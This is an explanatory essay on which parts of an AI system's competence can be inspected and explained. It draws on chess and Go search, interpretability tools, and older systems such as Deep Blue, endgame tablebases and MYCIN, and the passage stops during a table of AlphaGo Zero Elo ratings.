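# Which parts of an AI system's competence can be inspected and explained

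## What it means to inspect and explain a competence

A modern chess program chooses its move by combining a search routine written by programmers with a neural network produced by training. The search works through possible sequences of moves and replies, and it can log every position it visits so that a person can replay the whole search later. At the end of each line, the network converts the position into a number, say 0.62 on a scale where 1 means a certain win for White. The search compares these numbers and picks the move that leads to the best one against good replies. A person can therefore see that the program preferred one move to another because its line ended in 0.62 and the other's ended in 0.55. But the network outputs only the number, so a person can't tell from the log why the first position was rated 0.62.

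Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how AI systems work. It usually studies a competence rather than a single output. A competence is the ability to do well on a class of tasks, such as winning chess games or translating French. Some competence rests on explicit procedure, which consists of steps that people wrote as code or rules and that anyone with the code can read and replay. Some rests on learned judgement, which is an assessment or choice that a trained network computes from its stored numbers, without written rules.

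Most current systems contain both. In a chat assistant, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Ordinary code then picks a fragment, appends it and runs the network again. Other code stores the conversation or calls a calculator. Even the network runs on routines that programmers wrote for multiplying numbers, though they did not write the numbers themselves.

A person may be able to read the procedure a system follows without learning why the system performs well. A chess endgame table, for example, lists every position with a handful of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. Anyone can read the entries, and a program that follows the table never errs, but no entry gives a reason for its result. The program that builds the table by working backwards from checkmate is short and easy to follow. It explains why the entries are correct, but it doesn't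 provide a principle that a player could use in a game.

### What a neural network contains

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that describe the input, such as which piece stands on which square in chess, or which tokens (words or fragments of words) a text contains for a language model. The basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network, change with every input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

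A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts with random values, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with more examples, millions of times. The program is short and people can read it, but it produces a file of numbers.

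Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes a simplified layer in one line:

r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t))

Here r_ℓ(t) is the list for the token at position t when it reaches layer ℓ. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP part, a small ordinary network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Every part adds its result to the same list, so a researcher can study what each part reads from the list and what it adds.

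Someone who has every weight in a network can compute any of its outputs exactly, but that is not enough to explain them. Suppose a network has a billion weights and uses each of them once per token. A person doing one multiplication every five seconds would need almost 160 years to produce a single token by hand, and would learn nothing about why it was a good choice.

### Four tests of an explanation

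An explanation of a competence can succeed in some respects and fail in others, so it helps to put separate tests to it:

1. Does it describe the steps by which the system gets from input to output?
2. Does it predict outputs on new inputs, by some shorter route than running the system?
3. Does it predict failures, that is, where the system will go wrong?
4. Does it allow a person to edit the ability or rebuild it?

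In a comment on Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021), a forum post about Go programs, Donald Hobson used a square-root routine to show how unclear it is what "fully understanding" even a simple algorithm would involve. The usual routine takes a number a and a first guess x, and repeatedly replaces x with (x + a/x)/2. For a = 2 and a first guess of 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is right to five decimal places.

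The formula describes the steps, so the first test is easy. Explaining why it works takes a little algebra. After each step the new error equals the square of the old error divided by 2x, so small errors shrink very fast. From this a person can predict, without running anything, that the routine will return about 3 for an input of 9. They can also predict that a version that always stops after five steps will do badly when the first guess is far off, because a large error shrinks only by about half at each step. For an input of a million and a first guess of 1, it returns roughly 31,261, where the right answer is 1,000. For the fourth test, someone who understands the derivation can change the formula to (2x + a/x²)/3 to get cube roots. Someone who has only memorised the original formula can follow it perfectly but can't make these predictions or adapt it.

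A small network with one input and the simple neurons described above can learn square roots from examples between 0 and 100. Its weights contain no explicit steps for averaging or division. But its output is always a chain of straight segments joined at corners, and because there is only one input, a person can draw that chain. The drawing passes some of the tests. It gives the output between any two corners, and it shows that the network continues in a straight line beyond the last corner while the true curve keeps flattening, so the error grows without limit. It does not provide a line of code that someone could edit to get cube roots instead, which would take new training. Learned judgement can therefore be explained in some cases, but this drawing works only because the network has one input. A chess position has dozens, and a page of text has hundreds or thousands.

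### Lipton's three kinds of transparency, and Marr's levels

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates several properties that had been confused with one another in arguments about which models people can understand. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), one can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

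Simulatability is close to the first test but also requires that a person can do the work unaided. Size is therefore decisive, and Lipton concluded that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A long enough list of rules may be harder to grasp than a small network. Decomposability is relevant to the fourth test but does not guarantee passing it, because a label that sounds right may mislead. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

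A medical model that Lipton describes best illustrates the third test. The model predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Someone could find this problem by inspecting the model's rule, but not by measuring its accuracy on past patients.

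The meanings of Lipton's terms have since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses all three but defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output, with no mention of training. Read literally, this very weak standard would count any network with public weights as transparent.

The neuroscientist David Marr made a different set of distinctions in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how the physical machinery carries the algorithm out. For the square-root routine, these are the definition of a square root, the repeated averaging, and the circuits of the chip. A trained network fits this scheme awkwardly. People know its training goal and its hardware, but the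 weights specify its representations and algorithm in a form that people can't readily use. Most work on reverse-engineering networks is an attempt to describe that middle level in terms that they can.

### Calculation and recognition in human chess players

Psychologists observed the contrast between procedure and judgement in people before anyone observed it in networks. From 1938 to 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player, showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included grandmasters and two world champions. He expected the masters to find better moves and to calculate deeper. They found better moves but did not calculate deeper, as de Groot (1978) reports in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, whose first version appeared in Dutch in 1946. The masters looked at about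 as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but differed in which moves they thought of examining.

Memory experiments made it clearer what the masters had instead. De Groot began these experiments, and Chase and Simon repeated them in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

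Chase and Simon proposed that the master did better because he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item, not simply because he had a better memory. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master can recall 20 pieces or more, each item must cover four or five pieces. To find where one group ended and the next began, they timed the players, expecting them to place the pieces of one group in quick succession and then pause for two seconds or more before starting the next.

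Three players is a very small sample, and later work corrected some of the conclusions. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Simon, in which experts kept a slight but robust advantage even on random positions. This does little to weaken the theory, since a few familiar groups will appear by chance on a shuffled board. De Groot's claim about depth has held up less well. Campitelli and Gobet gave players complex positions and found that depth of search, speed of search and the number of positions examined all rose strongly with skill. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) repeated the original think-aloud procedure with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, though the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.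 Strong players therefore do calculate better when a position requires it, but recognition still seems to determine what they calculate.

The players could not report this recognition. Chase and Simon thought it was too fast, and probably too far from conscious introspection, for players to describe accurately when asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can pick out a face from a thousand others without being able to say how. An expert's explanation of a decision may well be useful, but it need not describe the process that produced the decision. A researcher studying a network has a large advantage over a psychologist, because the researcher can record every internal number, change any of them, and run the network again.

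### Four tools

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen concept from activations. For instance, they record a chess network's activations on thousands of positions, label each position by whether White is in check, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to those labels. If the probe predicts the labels well on new positions, the activations contain information about whether White is in check.

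A network's activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. In chess, whether White is in check follows from the positions of the pieces, so a network that carries the board from layer to layer will also carry many such facts, whether or not anything depends on them. If one activation recorded the check perfectly but every later weight attached to it were zero, a probe reading that activation would score 100 percent even though the activation had no influence on the output. A probe can also partly compute a concept itself, by combining information that the network never combines. Finding out what the network uses therefore requires changing its activations and observing how the output changes.

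Ablation, the crudest intervention, means removing part of a network, or setting it to zero, and measuring what the network then does worse. If removing one neuron from a chess network stops it recognising threats of checkmate but leaves the rest of its play unchanged, its recognition of those threats depended on that neuron. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour. For example, researchers can add the direction that separates formal from casual writing to a language model's activations and check whether its replies become more formal.

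Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those of another. Give a language model "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Italy is", copy some activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Zhao calls the first run clean and the second corrupted, and measures the part of the behaviour that the patch restores:

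restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", it might be 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The patch then recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the restored fraction is 0.75. The fraction can be below 0 or above 1 because the patched numbers may interact with the rest of the network in unexpected ways.

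A successful patch shows that the copied activations matter for this behaviour on these inputs, but not that they are the only thing that matters. A failed patch shows even less, since a second route through the network may do the same job, or the copied activations may not fit their new surroundings. Zhao therefore asks for several interventions whose results agree, and for explanations that name particular components, show how they fit together, predict behaviour on new examples and hold up under such experiments. That standard is close to the four tests, and it applies to only one behaviour on one range of inputs at a time. An account of how a model copies names, for example, does not explain how it answers questions of fact.

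### Knowing everything that a Go program knows

Filan set a concrete standard for a complete explanation in May 2021, when he challenged researchers to know everything that the best available Go program knew about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo, which combines a network with a search. Researchers could instead build a more understandable program if it played as well. He chose Go partly because the strong programs plan ahead, so cataloguing the patterns they detect would not be enough. He wrote that someone who succeeded should be able to tell how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without trying the strategy out, and to write a new program that played the same way without copying all its numbers. These requirements amount to the second, third and fourth tests at full strength.

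Hobson thought the strict version impossible. In general, the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is to run it, so if a Go program needs far more computation than a person can manage and no enormous shortcut exists, no person will work out its exact moves. He pointed out that explicit procedures have the same problem, since anyone can write a brute-force search of all moves and replies without knowing which move it will choose. Rebuilding faces a further obstacle, because a second network trained from different random starting values will play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. Whatever in the original comes from its starting values has no reason behind it to discover, and can only be copied.

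Filan conceded that an inexact description of how the program responds to a given strategy would be enough if it captured the relevant details, and that people could use a computer to help them, provided they had written the program themselves. This seems right, because Hobson's argument rules out predicting every move but does not rule out knowing in what kinds of position a program goes wrong, which is often what people most want from an explanation.

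Richard Ngo objected to the word "know". It is plainer and more informative to say that the sorting routine quicksort sorts lists than to say that it knows how to sort them. He thought that for some meanings of the word, the goal became wildly unmanageable, like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements. He also worried that several safety research plans had come to rely on very optimistic expectations of interpretability, and he wanted people to defend that assumption openly. Filan replied that the statements could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He said that he would be surprised if the work took less than ten person-years, and that he had no private reason to think it more feasible than it looked.

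The commenter Nisan suggested a milder goal, a system that correctly explains any game, move or principle on request, so that nobody has to hold it all in mind at once. He also asked whether the program's knowledge could be compressed into something like a one-year course for professional players. He saw reason for optimism, since a course can leave out anything in the weights that isn't knowledge and can build on concepts professionals already have. Whether he is right depends on how much of a network's skill comes down to principles and how much consists of many small numerical adjustments with no shorter description.

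## Explicit search: the part written as code

Search is the part of a game program that people can explain best, because people wrote it. The two main kinds are minimax with alpha-beta pruning and Monte Carlo tree search. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used minimax with alpha-beta pruning, and Stockfish, a leading chess engine today, also uses it. KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search in the form that AlphaZero made famous. Both methods build a search tree, a record of the moves and replies the program has examined from a position.

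### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Chess is far too large to search to the end, so the program stops after some number of moves and evaluates the positions it reached, called leaves. Minimax then works backwards from the leaves, taking the highest value among the available moves when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's.

Suppose White can play A or B, and the search stops after Black's reply. Black has two replies to A, leading to positions worth 0.55 and 0.70 on the scale where 1 means a certain win for White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth 0.55. The first reply to B that the program examines leads to 0.40. Black may have an even stronger reply, but B already can't be worth more than 0.40, which is less than A, so the program skips the remaining replies and plays A.

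Skipping those replies is called alpha-beta pruning. As the program searches the tree, it keeps track of alpha, the best result White can already guarantee, and beta, the lowest result Black can already hold White to. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, searching that position further cannot change the choice, so the program stops searching it. In the example, alpha is 0.55 when the program turns to B, and the first reply lowers beta to 0.40. Pruning always gives the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth.

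Alpha-beta pruning can greatly reduce the number of leaves minimax evaluates. With b moves in every position and a depth of d, minimax alone evaluates b^d leaves. If the program tries the best move first in every position, alpha-beta evaluates only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For 35 moves and a depth of six, that is 85,749 leaves instead of about 1.8 billion. Real programs save less because they order moves by rules of thumb, such as trying captures first, which don't always put the best move first.

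Pruning also limits what a person can learn from the log. The log shows that B is worth at most 0.40, but finding out exactly how much worse B is than A requires more search. The log does show why the program rejected B, since a single good reply is enough to refute a move.

### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its search grows the tree one position at a time and spends far more effort on some moves than on others. The neural network guides it with two outputs. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, known as its prior, and the value network estimates the result of the position. For each move the tree also stores a visit count N, a total value W and an average value Q = W/N. *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a program for several board games built on AlphaZero, divides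 the search into four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand and evaluate. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives priors for the next moves and a value for the position.
3. Back up. It carries the value back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, adds the value to its total and gets a new average. The value switches between the two players' points of view at each step, because what is good for one is bad for the other.
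4. Play. After a set number of these rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The term "Monte Carlo" comes from earlier programs, which evaluated a leaf by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead. It chooses the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average, because an average over two or three visits may be a fluke. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the program examines more replies.

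In the first step, the program selects the move a that has the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is the move being considered. Q(s,a) is the move's average value so far for the player who makes it, P(s,a) is its prior, and N(s,a) is its number of visits. The sum over all legal moves b is the total number of visits to moves from this position, and c sets the weight of exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the prior steers the search towards promising moves, while the visit counts steer it towards less-visited ones. As a move's own visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and Q matters more.

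Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made 15 visits from a position:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The program examines B next, although the network initially rated A twice as likely to be right. If the new leaf under B has a value of only 0.31, B's total rises from 2.75 to 3.06 and its average over six visits falls to 0.51. B's score then drops to about 0.77, A's rises to 0.83, and the program returns to A. A person can follow every step with a pocket calculator.

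The same person can't find out what is wrong with C. The program has never examined C because the network gave it a prior of 0.02, so its average of 0 is a placeholder. No line in the tree justifies that prior. If the averages of A and B stayed at 0.50 and 0.55, the program would first visit C only after about 390 total visits. If C were a sacrifice that wins by force, a program that stopped after 300 visits would miss it, and the log would contain no chess reason for the mistake.

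Programs differ in how they set c. *AlphaViT* keeps it constant, whereas in the original AlphaZero it rises slowly as the search goes on. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives the formula as c = log((ΣN + c_base + 1)/c_base) + c_init, with c_base = 19,652 and, in that paper's program, c_init = 2.5. Then c is 2.54 after 800 visits and about 4.3 after 100,000, so a long search is somewhat more likely to try neglected moves. *Chess AI* (2021) gives almost the same rule for AlphaZero. The formula is public and short, and anyone can calculate how changing c would affect the example above.

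### What a search tree can explain

A search tree is most useful for explaining why the program rejected a move. If White could have taken a pawn and didn't, a player can follow the capture down the tree to the reply that makes it a bad move. The tree also contains the principal variation, the sequence of moves the program rates best for both sides. In a Monte Carlo search, this consists of the most visited move at each step.

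The search tree can also show the effect of more time. If the program chooses move A after 1,000 visits and move B after 5,000, a person can compare the two trees and find which reply to A lowered A's average. A person can't do this with a network, because a single forward pass has no intermediate choices of move.

How satisfying these answers are depends on where the lines end. If a refutation ends in checkmate or the loss of a queen, any competent player can see the point. But many lines end in a quiet position, where the only guide is the network's evaluation, which comes without reasons. The priors that determine which lines are searched also come without reasons. The same search code with a different network would build a different tree.

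The search is also too large to read. Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to read them all. The principal variation is short enough to read, but it proves very little because it omits the opponent's other possible replies. A proof that White can secure a certain value six moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, has to cover every Black reply at three points. If Black has 35 replies each time, the proof contains almost 43,000 lines, even with only one White move per position.

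Go players have faced these limits since superhuman engines became freely available. *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022) compares such an engine to a teacher who can point but not speak. It shows a good move, the expected sequence, probabilities and score estimates, but gives no reasons. Players can't just memorise the good moves, because there are too many and each depends on the surrounding position. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suggest that players write down their own hypothesis about why they lost before using the engine to test it. This is sensible advice, because the player supplies the explanation and the engine looks for a refutation, which is something search does well.

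### Putting trees and engine lines into words

Several groups have tried using software to write the explanation. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gave a language model the recorded tree and let people ask questions in ordinary English, such as why the program chose one action or what would have happened after another. Earlier systems needed experts to write logical templates for each new task. In this one, the language model works out which position and action the question concerns, and hand-written rules then check whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the program searches further from that point before the model writes its reply.

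The extra search is the most valuable part of this design. If a person asked about the neglected move C, the system would investigate it, whereas the existing tree could offer only a low prior. But the test was very small, with 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. The model identified the right position in 20 cases but the right action in only 15, and 15 of its answers included all the evidence the researchers required. They checked only whether the evidence appeared, and no users took part.

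One of their examples shows how little that check guarantees. The model generates an explanation that the agent moved left because moving down was too risky, and lists that risk as 34.1 percent. A few lines later it lists the same risk as 78.4 percent. The risk of the chosen move was 58.4 percent, so only the second figure supports the explanation. The answer reads smoothly, so someone who didn't compare the numbers could easily miss the contradiction.

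*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) turns to improved versions of the search for better explanations. One of the best-known improvements marks positions as proven wins or losses when the search reaches the end of the game. A proven loss is a much better reason for rejecting a move than a low average score, because it doesn't depend on an evaluation. But in the middle of a chess or Go game, the search stops following most lines long before it can prove a result.

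Chess commentary is a harder test because a good comment has to pick out the few points that matter. *GameCommBench* (2026) distinguishes describing a move, analysing it and giving its historical background. Only analysis has to explain why someone played the move, and its errors are the hardest for a layman to spot. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain 325 chess moves. For four of the models, they compared commentary written from memory with commentary written with access to chess tools, including Stockfish's evaluations and lines. They then split each commentary into small claims and checked these with similar tools. For 125 of the moves, they also measured how many of the ideas in a human expert's annotation the model mentioned.

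| Model | Wrong claims, without and with tools | Expert ideas covered, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 30.1% → 57.2% |

Tools made every model more accurate, but no model covered much more than 60 percent of the expert's ideas, and GPT-5.4's coverage did not improve. An engine can confirm that a knight attacks a square without indicating whether this is the point of the move. The figures probably understate the models' coverage somewhat, because each annotation came from a single source, so a sound analysis along different lines earned no credit, and the automatic judge was stricter than the human players who checked its work. But the judge missed 21 percent of a set of errors that all four players confidently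 agreed on, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

The engine's scores are a poor guide to what deserves comment. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a system that wrote more about moves that changed the evaluation more. It wrote at length about shifts of 0.1 to 0.3, which human commentators ignore because the character of the position is the same. It also skipped sacrifices and quiet winning moves, because a strong move hardly changes the evaluation if the engine has already predicted it. A second version, which received the engine's internal activations, did better by writing at length where features such as king safety changed abruptly.

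*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) combines search with written explanation. It presents QUEEN, a small language model that reads activations from a Leela network. To improve QUEEN, the researchers have it name three promising moves in a position and explain the position after each one. Another language model merges these explanations into a single account of why one move is best and what is wrong with the others, and the researchers then train QUEEN on the merged text. The merging resembles the backup step in a tree search, with paragraphs in place of numbers, although Stockfish filters out bad moves along the way.

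After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating on the scale of the chess site Lichess had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, though the estimate rests on only 32 games. Its explanations are less reliable than its moves. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6 percent of the time, but the whole supporting line was free of mistakes only 68.8 percent of the time. In nearly a quarter of the puzzles, it therefore recommended a good move but supported it with a faulty line. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge also rated its use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations. A judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and think mistaken descriptions may survive the merging step.

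QUEEN explains its own moves, and these often differ from Leela's. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, the two chose different moves 53.8 percent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's choice and invent a justification for it. That seems fair, but the disagreement also means that QUEEN's explanations can't be used to explain how Leela judges a position.

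A fluent explanation can't give a procedure reasons it never contained. Three older systems test whether this problem would disappear if the whole system were readable and had no neural network.

### Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation

Deep Blue ran on 480 special chips and had no neural network. Each chip had a built-in evaluation function, which scored features of the position and added up the scores. The designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and to add more for every known weakness of computer play. A position might score 1.00 for an extra pawn, 0.25 for a rook on an open file and −0.40 for an exposed king, for a total of 0.85. A player can see how much each of these three features contributed to the total, whereas a neural network outputs only a single number.

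But each reason comes with a weight, and the weights are harder to justify than the features. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a note by a member of the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor, writes the evaluation as E(P) = Σ A_i F_i(P), where F_i measures a feature of position P and A_i is its weight. In 1988 the team used a program to fit these weights by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on a set of examples. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* also mentions this. So a small part of even this very readable evaluation was learned. If a rook on an open file was worth 0.25 and not 0.30, that was because 0.25 fitted the examples better.

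Reading the evaluation would also give a misleading picture of why such programs won. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff at an early computer world championship between Belle, which searched deeply with modest chess knowledge, and Chaos, which used its knowledge to search selectively. Belle's convincing win was perhaps the best evidence up to then that depth could more than make up for missing knowledge. Deep Blue chose its moves by comparing billions of evaluation sums at the ends of long lines of play, so a grandmaster could have agreed with every term in the evaluation and still not have foreseen the move. How much strength search adds to modern programs has to be measured, but in Deep Blue it clearly made up for much of what the simple evaluation terms missed.

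### Endgame tablebases

Endgame tables, or tablebases, need no evaluation function, because every result in them is exact. The backward calculation that produces one takes five steps:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move.
2. Mark the positions in which the side to move is checkmated as lost in zero moves.
3. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and record the shortest such win.
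4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and record the longest defence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Everything left over is a draw.

Five pieces can be arranged on a chessboard in at most 64⁵ ways, about a billion, including illegal and mirror-image positions. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built several such tables in the 1970s and 1980s. One covered king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. The American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win it against the table's best defence but could not do so within the 50 moves the rules allow. After two weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

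Since 1851, players had believed that a defender with a knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a certain fortress. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops almost always win, although it can take 66 moves. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, and John Roycroft, an authority on chess endgames, wanted to know whether a person could turn the table into usable knowledge. After studying the ending at length with the table's help, Roycroft could describe broad phases of the win, but he could not explain many of the best moves or reduce them to rules that would let a person play the ending reliably.

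Michie and Roycroft had an advantage over researchers who study networks, because every entry was correct and they could look up any position. But they could not find a shorter description of the moves. There may be one that nobody has discovered, or the ending may consist largely of exceptions. Nisan's proposed course for Go professionals faces the same uncertainty.

### The reasons behind MYCIN's rules

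MYCIN was a medical program from Stanford in the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It drew its conclusions from if-then rules that doctors had helped to write, and it could explain its reasoning on request. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanations began as a debugging aid, a command Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English version of the rule would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions.

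A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY repeatedly to trace its reasoning. In one session, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences. The first WHY produced a rule about suppressed immunity, the second a rule about steroids, and the third a rule linking steroids to the bacteria that might be causing the patient's meningitis. Each answer correctly reported the rule that had prompted the question.

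The gaps appeared when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with the same rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, quotes one of them: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule leaves out the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) gives the age as 7. A reader who has only the rule can't tell which age is better, or whether it would be safe to change it. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar rule, which combines two antibiotics without stating that they reinforce each other against a dangerous infection.

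The order of MYCIN's questions could be even less informative. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543. Sometimes the order was deliberate, as when a rule checked for meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, but the rule's author had not recorded why. A student reading the trace could not tell whether the order reflected a medical strategy or only the rule numbering. The numbers attached to the conclusions were ambiguous too. A 0.4 for *E. coli* reflected both how likely the bacterium was and how important it was to consider it in treatment.

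The doctors often hadn't consciously used the reasons that were missing from their rules. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. They had learned connections that worked and no longer used the reasons for them day to day, if they had ever known them. Chase and Simon suspected something similar of chess masters.

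Still, people could put many of the reasons back. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site and multiplies there. The program could then explain that alcoholism matters because it lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. Another rule, on protein in the spinal fluid, was a hard-to-read table of five ranges with several numbers for each. An expert summarized it in one sentence, saying that a low value suggests a virus, while a high one suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The underlying principle was that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. Roycroft had looked for this kind of summary in the endgame table without finding one.

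But a reason can help people remember a rule without being true. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited the explanation, but the diagnostic rule still worked. By 1993 Clancey had come to see a justification as a design rationale rather than an objective record of why a rule is correct. He thought it should record what was wrong with the earlier version of the rule and how the rule had been used, so that people could improve it when circumstances changed.

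## How much strength comes from search and how much from the network

A game program's search code is readable, but reading it explains little if the network supplies most of the strength. If a chess program plays almost as well with the search switched off and the network choosing each move in a single forward pass, then understanding every line of the search code explains only the small improvement that the search adds. Researchers have tried to measure the two contributions by removing the search, varying the amount of search, and replacing the evaluation it relies on.

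### Elo ratings

Most of these measurements use Elo ratings, which give each player a number so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. A win scores 1 and a draw scores a half. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. A gap of 400 gives 0.91.

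Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction, so search can't be said to supply 40 percent of a program's rating. Ratings from different groups of players can't be compared. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish 3652 on a list of chess engines and a network without search 2895 on the chess site Lichess, but the difference between those numbers doesn't measure how much stronger Stockfish is. The rating formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this fails completely in rock-paper-scissors.

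### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself and was the forerunner of AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a tournament in which the program's network also played on its own, always choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds per move.

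| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

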